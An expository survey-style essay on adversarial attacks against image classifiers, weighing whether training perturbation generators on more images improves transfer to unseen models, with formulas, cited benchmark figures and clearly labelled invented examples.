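# Does training an adversarial generator on more images make its attacks transfer better to unseen models?

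## Adversarial examples, transfer, and the two ways of making them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers call the change a perturbation. Most research uses photographs and image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. The attacker shifts the colour values of the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that had correctly labelled the picture a washing machine then gives it another label.

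Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such a perturbation for every image they tried. The perturbations were largely specific to the network they were made for, but some also worked on networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on entirely different images. When the team altered images of handwritten digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, a similar network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors in that second network.

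This carrying-over is called transfer. The attacker crafts the attack using a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and then uses it against an unseen model, which played no part in the crafting. Transfer matters because companies that run classifiers usually keep the weights private. An attacker could instead query the hidden model many times and build a copy from its answers, but transfer needs no queries, and Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, considered the copying approach impractical for large image datasets. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) demonstrated the danger of transfer by printing altered photographs and pointing a phone at them. The phone's app mislabelled the photographs, even though they had not used its model to craft the attack.

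The set limit, called the perturbation budget and written epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues mostly used budgets of 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they notice them at all. Budgets of 10 and 16 have since become common. Success rates at different budgets are not comparable, because a bigger budget makes every attack easier.

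*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods for making transferable examples into two families. A per-image attack optimises each perturbation from scratch on a single image. A generator is a second neural network, trained on thousands of images, that produces a perturbation for a new image in a single pass. Advocates of generators argue that training on many images prevents overfitting and therefore makes the attacks work better on unseen models. Whether they are right depends largely on what the attacks would otherwise overfit to.

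### Attacks optimised for each image

The basic per-image attack, as Kurakin and colleagues formulated it, uses a loss function $J(x,y)$ whose value grows as the surrogate becomes less confident that image $x$ belongs to its true class $y$. The attacker keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and changes the image to increase this loss, whereas training a classifier changes the weights to reduce it.

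The attack starts from the clean image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. Then it clips: any pixel value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, goes back to the nearest permitted value. The attack repeats all this from the new image. As a formula:

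$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\right) \right\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 and repeated it twenty times for a budget of 16. For a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the same procedure steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that class.

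Taking repeated small steps almost never fails on the surrogate, but it does rather badly on other models, and worse than a cruder attack that takes a single large step. Dong and colleagues measured both attacks, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4, a later network of the same family, as the unseen model. The single-step attack succeeded on 72.3% of images on the surrogate and 28.2% on the unseen model, while the repeated version succeeded on 100% and 22.8%. Their explanation is that repeated small steps settle into a poor local maximum of the loss that exists for this surrogate and not for other models, and so "overfit" the surrogate. The attack has no training set of its own, so the overfitting is entirely to the surrogate.

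Three additions to the basic procedure have become standard:

- Momentum steps along a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone, which steadies the direction and helps the attack escape poor local maxima.
- Random input transformations resize and pad the image at random before some of the gradient computations, so that the perturbation cannot rely on one exact alignment of pixels.
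- Translation smoothing blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel before each step, a cheap substitute for optimising over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

Momentum raised the transfer rate in Dong and colleagues' tests on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the resizing and padding. In its own tests between the same two networks, on 5,000 images at a budget of 15, the basic attack transferred to 14.8% of images, random transformations raised that to 35.5%, and transformations with momentum raised it to 63.9%. These methods perturb each image without using any others. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing makes transfer worse when the surrogate has been hardened against attack.

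### Training a generator

A generator moves the work to an earlier stage. The attacker trains a network $G$ with weights $\theta$ once, and afterwards only runs it. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, set out a training loop that is typical:

1. Sample a batch of images from the training set.
2. Run them through the generator, which returns altered versions with no limit yet on the size of the change.
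3. Clip each altered image to within $\epsilon$ of its original.
4. Pass the clipped images through the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen, and compute the loss.
5. Send the gradient back through the surrogate into the generator, and update only the generator's weights, so that the loss goes up.

The loop runs until the generator stops improving. Other designs enforce the same budget differently. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), the generator outputs only the perturbation, and every entry is scaled down by the same factor if the largest exceeds $\epsilon$.

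Over a training set of $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loop looks for the weights that maximise an average:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\left(\mathrm{Clip}_{x_i,\epsilon}\{G_\theta(x_i)\},\, y_i\right)$$

Here $J$ stands for whatever loss the designers choose, from ordinary cross-entropy to measures of the surrogate's internal features. The labels $y_i$ need not be the true ones, since the surrogate's own predictions on the clean images will do. A per-image attack on the same $N$ pictures would solve $N$ separate problems, each with its own pixels as the unknowns:

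$$\max_{x_i'} \; J(x_i', y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

The subscript $\infty$ means that the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel value.

A per-image attack can find a different alteration for every image, but a generator uses one set of weights for all of them, so it favours alterations that work on many images. This is why a larger $N$ should reduce overfitting to the training images, just as more data does for ordinary classifiers. But the loss $J$ in every term of the average comes from the same surrogate, so raising $N$ adds images without adding models. Any benefit against unseen models must therefore be indirect.

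After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate and can generate attacks quickly. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image for a generator trained against Inception-v3, compared with minutes for a strong per-image method in some cases.

### Generators that read the image and generators that do not

The generator in the formula above takes an image as input, so each image gets its own perturbation. Another kind of generator takes random noise instead and produces a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern meant to fool a model on most images.

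Universal perturbations are older than the generators that make them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined one as a pattern $v$, within the budget, such that for images $x$ drawn from the distribution of natural photographs the classifier $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\left(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for some small $\delta$. They built theirs without any generator. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, and whenever the current pattern fails on an image it adds the smallest extra change that would succeed there, then shrinks the result back to the budget.

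Poursaeed and colleagues replaced this with a network that converts one fixed pattern of random noise into a universal perturbation. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a network that turns any random list of ten numbers into a universal perturbation, so each new list gives a new pattern. Its loss includes a second term that rewards differences between the patterns. Both methods still need training images, because the loss is averaged over images with the pattern added. The only change to the formula is that $x_i + G_\theta(z)$, where $z$ is the noise, replaces the altered image.

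Reading the image did not always help the generator in tests by Poursaeed and colleagues, although one would expect it to, since a generator can learn to ignore its input. At a budget of 10, with each attack tested on its own surrogate, the image-reading generator changed the label of 98.3% of images on Inception-v3, against 82.7% for the universal pattern. On VGG-16, an older network, the universal pattern did slightly better, at 83.7% against 80.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues also report that their image-reading generators converged to simple patterns that work on most images, although the patterns do pick up features of the underlying image. The two kinds of attack are therefore less distinct in practice than in definition. The terminology can also be confusing. Naseer and colleagues call their generator "instance-agnostic" because it applies the same function to every image, even though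 it reads the image.

### Measuring success

The usual measure for an attack that accepts any wrong answer is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. For $m$ test images it is

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. Zero is not the natural baseline for this number. Naseer and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise at a budget of 10 and saw fooling rates of 23.6% on the classifier VGG-19 and 17.1% on another, DenseNet-121. An attack that scores 30% on an unseen model has achieved a good deal less than the figure suggests.

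Other papers use related definitions under the same or similar names. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, count an attack as successful when the model's prediction differs from the true label. This success rate is close to the fooling rate if the model classified nearly all the clean images correctly. Gu and colleagues' definition of the fooling rate differs more, because it is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the unseen model. An attack that often fails on its own surrogate can still score well, because those failures are excluded.

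Targeted attacks face a much harder test, the targeted success rate, which is the share of images that a model assigns to the class the attacker chose. Poursaeed and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen target classes on Inception-v3 at a budget of 10. Their image-reading generators averaged 89.1% and their universal patterns averaged 52.0%, both on the surrogate. Transferring a targeted attack to another model is harder still. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, one targeted per-image method hit the chosen class on 100% of images on its surrogate, ResNet-50, but on 6.2% on VGG-16.

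### The image gap and the model gap

A generator's attacks can work less well on an unseen model for two reasons. The generator may have overfitted to its training images, which makes its attacks weaker on new images even against the surrogate. Or it may have overfitted to the surrogate, which makes its attacks weaker against other models on any images. These two kinds of overfitting may need different remedies.

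Three measurements separate them, all taken with the same budget and the same definition of success. Let $A$ be success on the surrogate for training images, $B$ success on the surrogate for new images, and $C$ success on unseen models for those same new images. Then

$$\text{image gap} = A - B, \qquad \text{model gap} = B - C$$

and it follows at once that

$$C = A - (\text{image gap}) - (\text{model gap}).$$

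An attack's success on unseen models equals its success on the training images minus both gaps. Either gap can be negative, since an attack may do better on the new images or on the other models.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published all three numbers for universal perturbations, which they described as "doubly universal" because they work across images and across networks. They computed one pattern from 10,000 images, with GoogLeNet as the surrogate and a budget of 10. It fooled GoogLeNet on 80.8% of those images and on 78.9% of the 50,000 validation images, an image gap of 1.9 points. On the validation images, it fooled five other networks at rates between 39.2% and 46.2%, averaging 42.9%, so the model gap was 36 points. The model gap was much larger than the image gap, though this is a single case from 2016 and the attack was not a trained generator. With CaffeNet as the surrogate,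 the image gap was slightly negative.

Papers on generators often leave out the first measurement. Poursaeed and colleagues, for instance, report classification results only on validation images, so we can calculate the model gap but not the image gap. A per-image attack has no image gap because it optimises on the image it attacks and has no training images to overfit, so its whole shortfall is model gap. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the basic repeated-step attack succeeded on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. The model gaps were therefore 63 and 92 percentage points.

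The equation only shows how the terms add up, so it can't predict whether training on more images will improve transfer. More images might shrink the image gap, but the other terms, including the model gap, could change at the same time. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. Outcomes 2 and 3 are two possible results of the same experiment, in which generator 1 is retrained on a hundred times as many images.

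| Invented example | Surrogate, training images (A) | Surrogate, new images (B) | Unseen models, new images (C) | Image gap | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1: 1,000 images | 95% | 85% | 50% | 10 | 35 |
| Outcome 2: 100,000 images | 92% | 91% | 56% | 1 | 35 |
| Outcome 3: 100,000 images | 92% | 91% | 66% | 1 | 25 |

In outcomes 2 and 3, the image gap shrinks to one point, and success on the training images falls by three points because one network has to work on far more images. In outcome 2 the larger training set has no other effect on the generator, so transfer rises by six points and more data could add very little. In outcome 3 the larger set also pushes the generator towards perturbations that exploit weaknesses shared by other models, and transfer rises by sixteen points. The more ambitious argument for adding images requires something like outcome 3. Columns A and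 B are the same in both outcomes, so they can't be distinguished by success on the surrogate. They can be distinguished only by an experiment that varies the number of images, keeps the surrogate, the loss and the amount of training fixed, and measures success on unseen models.

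## The case that more training images improve transfer

Advocates of generators expect a large training set to make the attack work on more new images and depend less on the surrogate. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) make this case most fully in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They write that per-image attacks are slow and prone to "overfitting to the training data and model", whereas generators transfer well because they learn from "entire data distributions".

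We can think of a per-image attack as training on a single image. The optimiser can exploit any quirk in how the surrogate responds to that image's pixels, and there is no second image to show that the quirk is specific to the first.

Other advocates emphasize learning from a distribution of images. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* contrasts attacks that treat each picture separately with a learned function that finds "adversarial patterns on a data distribution instead of a single sample". It also acknowledges that learned attacks had previously transferred worse than per-image ones, and it attributes its own success largely to a new loss function. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) observe that the directions a per-image attack finds vary between models. They recommend "global loss functions defined over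 distributions", but they trained on a fixed set of 50,000 photographs.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) take the idea furthest in *AnyAttack*. They trained a generator on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, so that it would "learn comprehensive noise patterns from diverse image data". The training ran for 520,000 steps of 1,800 images each, enough to go through the collection more than twice. They present the result as a foundation model for attacks, a large general model that others can adapt to particular tasks.

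### How more images could loosen the tie to one surrogate

The argument starts from the fact that a generator has the same number of weights whether it trains on ten images or on all 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Separate attacks on every ImageNet image would have about 193 billion numbers to adjust, because each image has 150,528 colour values at 224 by 224 pixels. A generator could in principle store a separate solution for each of ten images, but with 1.28 million it has to reuse on one image what it learned on others. Yang and colleagues went through ImageNet only once, so their generator had little chance to memorise any single picture.

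Training then averages the signals from all these images. The simplest case is a universal perturbation. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss on image $i$, and split it into four parts:

$$g_i = c + m + r_i + e_i$$

- $c$ raises the loss on most images and most models.
- $m$ raises the loss on most images, but only for this surrogate.
- $r_i$ raises the loss on image $i$ alone, but for most models.
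- $e_i$ raises the loss on image $i$ alone and only for this surrogate.

Real gradients do not come apart so neatly, and they change as the perturbation grows. The split is still useful for seeing what an average over $N$ images keeps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = c + m + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i + e_i)$$

If the image-specific parts vary independently around zero, the last term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so training on 100 times as many images reduces it to about a tenth. A generator that takes the image as input can keep some of $r_i$ and $e_i$, but only what its shared weights can predict from that image. Zhang and colleagues added further averaging during training by applying each noise pattern to unrelated images in five different shuffles, so that a pattern that suited only one image would score badly.

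Averaging over images therefore removes $e_i$, which is useless against other models, but also much of $r_i$, which would have helped the attacker. It can't remove $m$, because every gradient comes from the same surrogate. The case for more images is strongest if $e_i$ accounts for most of what ties a per-image attack to its surrogate and $m$ is small. Advocates have a reason to expect this, since classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar features, so a pattern that disturbs thousands of different pictures probably disrupts features that most classifiers use.

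There is decent evidence that training on many images produces patterns shared across images. Gu and colleagues describe an attack with a small trainable layer that reshapes the gradient before the attacker uses it. When its designers tuned that layer on many images, the perturbations converged to a single pattern whatever the input, although the objective didn't require this. *NAT* (2025) also reports that generators often produce the same pattern for different images, and calls this a weakness.

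It is harder to find evidence that the common patterns belong to $c$ and not to $m$. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) describes an attack network that helps AI-made pictures get past detectors. In one experiment, the network trained on pictures from one image-making model and then attacked the same detector with pictures from another. In most combinations, the attack substantially reduced the number of fakes the detector caught. The paper's explanation is that the network often learns "detector-specific vulnerabilities" that pictures from different sources share. If so, the attack carried over to new kinds of images through $m$.

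### One learned function in place of many optimisations

The word "amortized" in that title refers to the general technique of training one function to output approximate solutions to thousands of similar problems, so that most of the computation happens once, during training. Here each problem is to find the most damaging permitted change to one image, and the generator is the function.

On the surrogate, a generator can at best equal perfect separate solutions:

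$$\max_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\left(\mathrm{Clip}_{x_i,\epsilon}\{G_\theta(x_i)\},y_i\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x_i',y_i)$$

The left side can be lower because all the images share the weights $\theta$. Usually this difference is a drawback accepted in exchange for speed. In the argument for generators it is an advantage, because the last bit of loss that an optimiser gains on the surrogate is the most likely to come from quirks of that particular model. Stopping a classifier's training early can help it on new data for much the same reason.

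However, amortisation alone would not improve transfer. A generator with unlimited capacity and perfect training would reproduce the solutions found by optimising each image separately, including their faults. On this account, training on many images matters because the generator's weights cannot reproduce that many separate solutions.

### The early evidence that per-image attacks overfit

The idea that attacks overfit to their source network predates most adversarial generators. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) crafted attacks on 1,000 images at a budget of 16 and tested how well they transferred between four closely related networks. Two of these were copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Of the single-step attacks that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the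 second, compared with 46% for the basic repeated-step attack. Another repeated-step attack, which pushed each image towards the class the network considered least likely, transferred only 13% of the time, though it fooled its source network almost every time. The paper suggested that repeated-step methods "tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but did not study this further.

The results from Kurakin and colleagues are less clear-cut than later accounts suggest. The percentages above leave out images on which an attack failed against its own source, and the single-step attack failed more often. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every image, the second copy's error rate was 52% under the single-step attack and 51% under the basic repeated-step one. The gap was larger, 28% against 17%, when an error meant that the true class was missing from the network's five best guesses. The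 least-likely-class attack was well behind on the ordinary count, with an error rate of 32%, and a network of this kind gets about 22% of unaltered images wrong. But that attack differed from the single-step one in its goal as well as in its number of steps.

Later measurements, including those by Dong and colleagues, show the pattern more clearly. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the single-step attack succeeded on only 49.2% of images on its surrogate, ResNet-50, but it succeeded on 54.6% on VGG-16, compared with 36.5% for the basic repeated-step attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) repeats the earlier explanation that iterative attacks overfit to particular model architectures.

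All of this concerns overfitting to the model, so it reveals a fault in per-image attacks without showing that more images would cure it.

### Momentum and transformations as substitutes for images

If one image gives the optimiser too little to go on, an attacker without a dataset could try to manufacture variety from that image. Momentum can be read this way. Its running total of gradients is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\|_1}$$

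where $\mu$ sets how much the past counts. Every gradient comes from a slightly different version of the picture, so the total favours directions on which many versions agree. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the basic attack's success on VGG-16 to 57.9%, with 99.9% on the surrogate. A refinement called variance tuning samples random points around the current image and, in effect, steps along their average gradient. It reached 70.8%. Averaging gradients does help against unseen models, then, and taking many steps need not hurt.

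Random resizing and other input transformations fit the same reading, but they also fit a rival one. An attack that averages over $K$ transformed copies of an image follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\, \ell\left(f(T_k(x)),\,y\right)$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $\ell$ the loss on its output and $T_k$ a transformation. We can regard $T_k(x)$ as a new image shown to the old model. We can equally regard $f(T_k(\cdot))$ as a new model looking at the old image. The attacker has gained images on one reading and models on the other, and the formula is the same. Gu and colleagues lean towards models: they explain the benefit as "preventing overfitting to the surrogate model". They also describe an attack that uses dimmed copies, with the pixel values halved, quartered and so on, whose designers call the technique "model augmentation". The success of transformations is therefore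 weak support for the view that attackers need more images.

The Admix attack comes closer to using extra data. It blends a faint copy of a random photograph from another class into the image and keeps the original label. Gu and colleagues report that this improves transfer. Yet when Yang and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, Admix succeeded on 30.8% of images, while the attack that uses dimmed copies of the same image succeeded on 37.4%. The test compared whole attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of blending, but it provides no evidence that using other photographs improves transfer more than using more versions of the same one.

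Generators also seem to benefit from altered copies of their training images. Naseer and colleagues trained theirs with rotated, cropped, flipped and recoloured copies and saw a "significant jump" in targeted transfer. The number of original images stayed the same, but the change also added a term to the loss, so the copies may not account for the whole gain.

### Three predictions

The argument makes three predictions that researchers can test at a fixed perturbation budget:

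1. Transfer rises with the number of training images when the surrogate, the loss and the amount of training stay the same. Since the image-specific remainder shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the rise should be steep at first and then level off. If the curve is already flat at a few hundred images, collections of millions add nothing by their size.
2. Success on unseen models rises by more than success on the surrogate for new images, so the model gap narrows, as in outcome 3 of the invented example above.
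3. Generators beat per-image attacks that use the same surrogate. Yang and colleagues report such a win, as does *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. A fair test would give the per-image attacks momentum and transformations, and it would give both sides the same loss, since a generator could otherwise win for reasons that have nothing to do with its training images.

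## The case that the number of images is not what limits transfer

An attack on an unseen model has to work on a new model as well as on new images, and a larger training set doesn't add any models. Someone who doubts that larger training sets improve transfer can still accept that a generator trained on many images can't memorise each one, and that what it learns works on images it has never seen.

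### Images and models are separate samples

Ideally, the designers of a generator would maximise its average loss over all natural photographs and over every classifier an attacker might face. They have to make do with a sample of each. With $N$ training images and $S$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_S$, they maximise

$$\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\ell\left(f_j(x_i^{adv}),\,y_i\right)$$

where $x_i^{adv}$ is the generator's altered version of image $i$. The training loop described earlier has one surrogate, so $S = 1$. As $N$ grows, this average becomes a better estimate of how the attack does on all photographs, but only against that surrogate. A doctor who takes one patient's blood pressure a million times will know it very precisely and will have learned little about anyone else's.

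More images should therefore shrink the image gap, but they need not shrink the model gap. The earlier split of the gradient into four parts extends to several surrogates. Let $m_j$ be the part peculiar to surrogate $j$, and $e_{ij}$ the part peculiar to one pairing of image and surrogate. The average over both samples is

$$c + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} m_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i + \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}$$

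As before, adding images shrinks the $r$ and $e$ terms but leaves $m$ alone. Adding surrogates shrinks $m$, and $e$ along with it.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the idea of models as a sample on a formal footing. They took the usual theory of how classifiers generalise to new data and swapped the roles of data and models. For an adversarial example $x$ with true class $y$, they compare the average loss over a whole population of models with the average over the $S$ surrogates:

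$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\ell\left(f_j(x),y\right)$$

The attacker wants a large $L_P$ but can only maximise $L_E$. If $x^*$ is the best possible example within the budget, the shortfall satisfies

$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(x) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_{x}\left|L_P(x) - L_E(x)\right|$$

and Yao and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall that tightens roughly as $1/\sqrt{S}$, provided the surrogates don't depend too heavily on one another. The number of images does not appear in the result. That is less telling than it looks, because the theory covers attacks on one image at a time and so has no training set to count.

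Even this picture may be too hopeful about models. Researchers usually test a generator on photographs from the same source as its training images, so training on a larger sample reliably prepares it better for the test images. An unseen model, though, may be nothing like the surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target. The two learned from the same dataset but differ in architecture and training, so the standard guarantees, which assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution, could be misleading. The paper's guarantee needs an extra term for the difference between the populations of surrogate and target models.

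A third result covers generators directly. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, bound an attack's error, meaning its failure to produce the chosen class, on an unseen model $h_b$:

$$\mathcal{E}(h_b) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s) + \sup_{h,h'}\hat{\mathcal{E}}(h,h') + \Omega$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s)$ is the surrogate's error on the training images. The supremum is the largest disagreement about the altered images between any two classifiers that do the ordinary task well. The remainder $\Omega$ appears when the proof replaces an average over all images with an average over the training images. More images should therefore help most directly by reducing $\Omega$, which Zhao and colleagues call a minor term that designers can usually neglect. They add that most targeted attacks address only the surrogate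 error, not the disagreement between models.

The bound doesn't rule out a benefit from more images. It is a worst case over pairs of classifiers, and the real target may be much closer to the surrogate. The disagreement also depends on what the generator produces, so a generator trained on more images might produce alterations on which models agree, though the bound gives no reason to expect this.

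### The missing premise

The argument for more images also assumes that patterns shared across images are shared across models. In the notation above, $m$ must be small compared with $c$, and adding images cannot make this true.

The premise should hold in some circumstances. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, reason that accurate classifiers must draw similar boundaries between classes, since all of them come close to the true ones. In their ImageNet tests, attacks made on surrogates with large test errors transferred badly. The premise is also plausible when the surrogate and the unseen model are closely related. At a budget of 15, repeated-step attacks crafted on VGG-13 succeeded on 90.7% of images against VGG-16.

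The same VGG-13 attacks succeeded on only 10.8% of images against ResNet-101. Transfer also depends on direction. Attacks from DenseNet-121 succeeded on 58.7% of images against VGG-13, but attacks from VGG-13 succeeded on only 15.9% against DenseNet-121. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity is symmetric, so similar boundaries can't be the whole explanation. These were per-image attacks, but the pattern looks much the same for trained generators. Zhao and colleagues list targeted results for Poursaeed and colleagues' generator at a budget of 16. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the attacks produced the chosen class for 98.2% of new images on VGG-19 itself, but only 16.2% on DenseNet-121. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rate on DenseNet-121 was 71.7%.

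So the premise seems to hold fairly well for some surrogates and badly for others. Advocates who rely on it need to show which surrogates it holds for, and they can't determine that from the number of training images.

### An illustration in three parts

A toy example with invented lengths shows what follows if the premise fails. Suppose that the direction in which an attack pushes an image is the sum of three parts at right angles to one another:

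- a part that works on all models, with length 1;
- a part peculiar to the surrogate, with length 1;
- a part peculiar to the image, with length 3.

The image's part lumps together $r_i$ and $e_i$, and the example treats both as useless against unseen models. Averaging over $N$ images divides its length by $\sqrt{N}$. Averaging over $S$ surrogates whose peculiar parts are independent divides the length of the surrogate's part by $\sqrt{S}$. The cosine of the angle between the resulting direction and the shared part then measures how well the attack is aimed at unseen models, from 0 for no aim at all to 1 for perfect aim:

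$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{S} + \frac{9}{N}}}$$

| Training images (N) | Cosine, one surrogate | Cosine, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.89 |

With one surrogate, going from one image to a hundred more than doubles the cosine. Adding any number of images after that would raise it by less than 0.02, because the cosine can never exceed $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. With four surrogates the limit is 0.89. The number of images still matters a great deal at first. An attacker with one image gains almost nothing from three more surrogates, because the image's own part is much larger than the other parts. At nine images, the image's part has shrunk to the length of the surrogate's part, and beyond that the surrogate is the bigger obstacle.

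The ceiling depends on the invented lengths. If the surrogate's peculiar part had length 0.3 instead of 1, a single surrogate would allow a cosine of up to 0.96, and the objection would be much weaker. The figure for four surrogates also assumes that their peculiar parts are independent. If half the squared length of each peculiar part came from an architecture that all four shared, the ceiling would be 0.78.

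He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, measured lengths of roughly this kind on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting weights and attacked the first copy, one image at a time. They then attacked the other nine copies together to find a direction common to them, and subtracted the original perturbation's component in that direction. The remainder, which was specific to the first copy, had a length of 1.319, compared with 0.386 for the common part. These lengths give a cosine of 0.28 between the original perturbation and the common direction.

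The two parts behaved as expected from the toy example. On its own, the peculiar part fooled the first copy on 60.2% of images but five fresh copies on only 20.3%. The common part fooled the first copy on 63.7% and the fresh copies on 59.5%. When He and colleagues remixed the parts two to one in favour of the common one, success on fresh copies rose from 51.0% to 65.2%, while success on the first copy fell by about one point. The remix needed no extra images, but it needed nine extra models.

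Each perturbation came from a single image, so the peculiar part mixes $m$ with $e_i$, and 1.319 is not the length of $m$ alone. A larger training set would average $e_i$ away. He and colleagues suggest extending their method to universal perturbations, which would come much closer to measuring $m$ itself. A small value would support the advocates' case.

### Where the toy example misleads

The example assumes that training completely averages out the image's part, which suits a universal perturbation. A generator that takes the image as input can keep some of that part however many images it trains on, so its cosine could level off below 0.71. Even so, full averaging sometimes happens, as with the gradient-reshaping layer in the survey by Gu and colleagues.

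It is more serious that the image's own directions may transfer. A perturbation that hides the one feature by which most classifiers recognise a particular dog is specific to that picture and could still fool most of them. If a share $\rho$ of the squared length of the image's part works on other models, then with one surrogate the useful share of the whole attack is

$$\frac{1 + 9\rho/N}{2 + 9/N}$$

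At $\rho = 0$ this quantity is the square of the cosine in the table. At $\rho = 1/2$ it equals one half for every $N$, so the number of images makes no difference. Above one half, adding images makes the attack worse, because averaging then removes more useful material than useless material. Per-image attacks with momentum or variance tuning transfer fairly well, so $\rho$ is presumably well above zero, which further weakens the case for more images.

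The cosine also doesn't measure the attack's success rate. Classifiers respond highly nonlinearly to perturbations, so a small increase in the cosine might push many images across a decision boundary or hardly any.

### Overfitting to a context, and making do with a few thousand images

*AIM* (2025), which uses an additional image to guide the generator, similarly warns that a generator trained on a specific dataset or surrogate architecture may overfit to "that particular context". Training on more images from the same dataset would change neither the dataset nor the surrogate. *AIM* still favors generators over per-image attacks, which it says often transfer worse. It gives the warning as a motive for its design and doesn't vary the number of images, so the warning is a hypothesis.

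Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, make a related criticism of earlier work on universal perturbations, which trained against one fixed set of weights. They distinguish "cross-sample universality" from "cross-model transferability". For each batch of images, their method first changes the surrogate's weights slightly, keeping them close to the originals, so that it classifies the clean images better. It then adjusts the images in a similar way and updates the perturbation using the altered model and images. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly different model each time, though every version is derived from the same surrogate.

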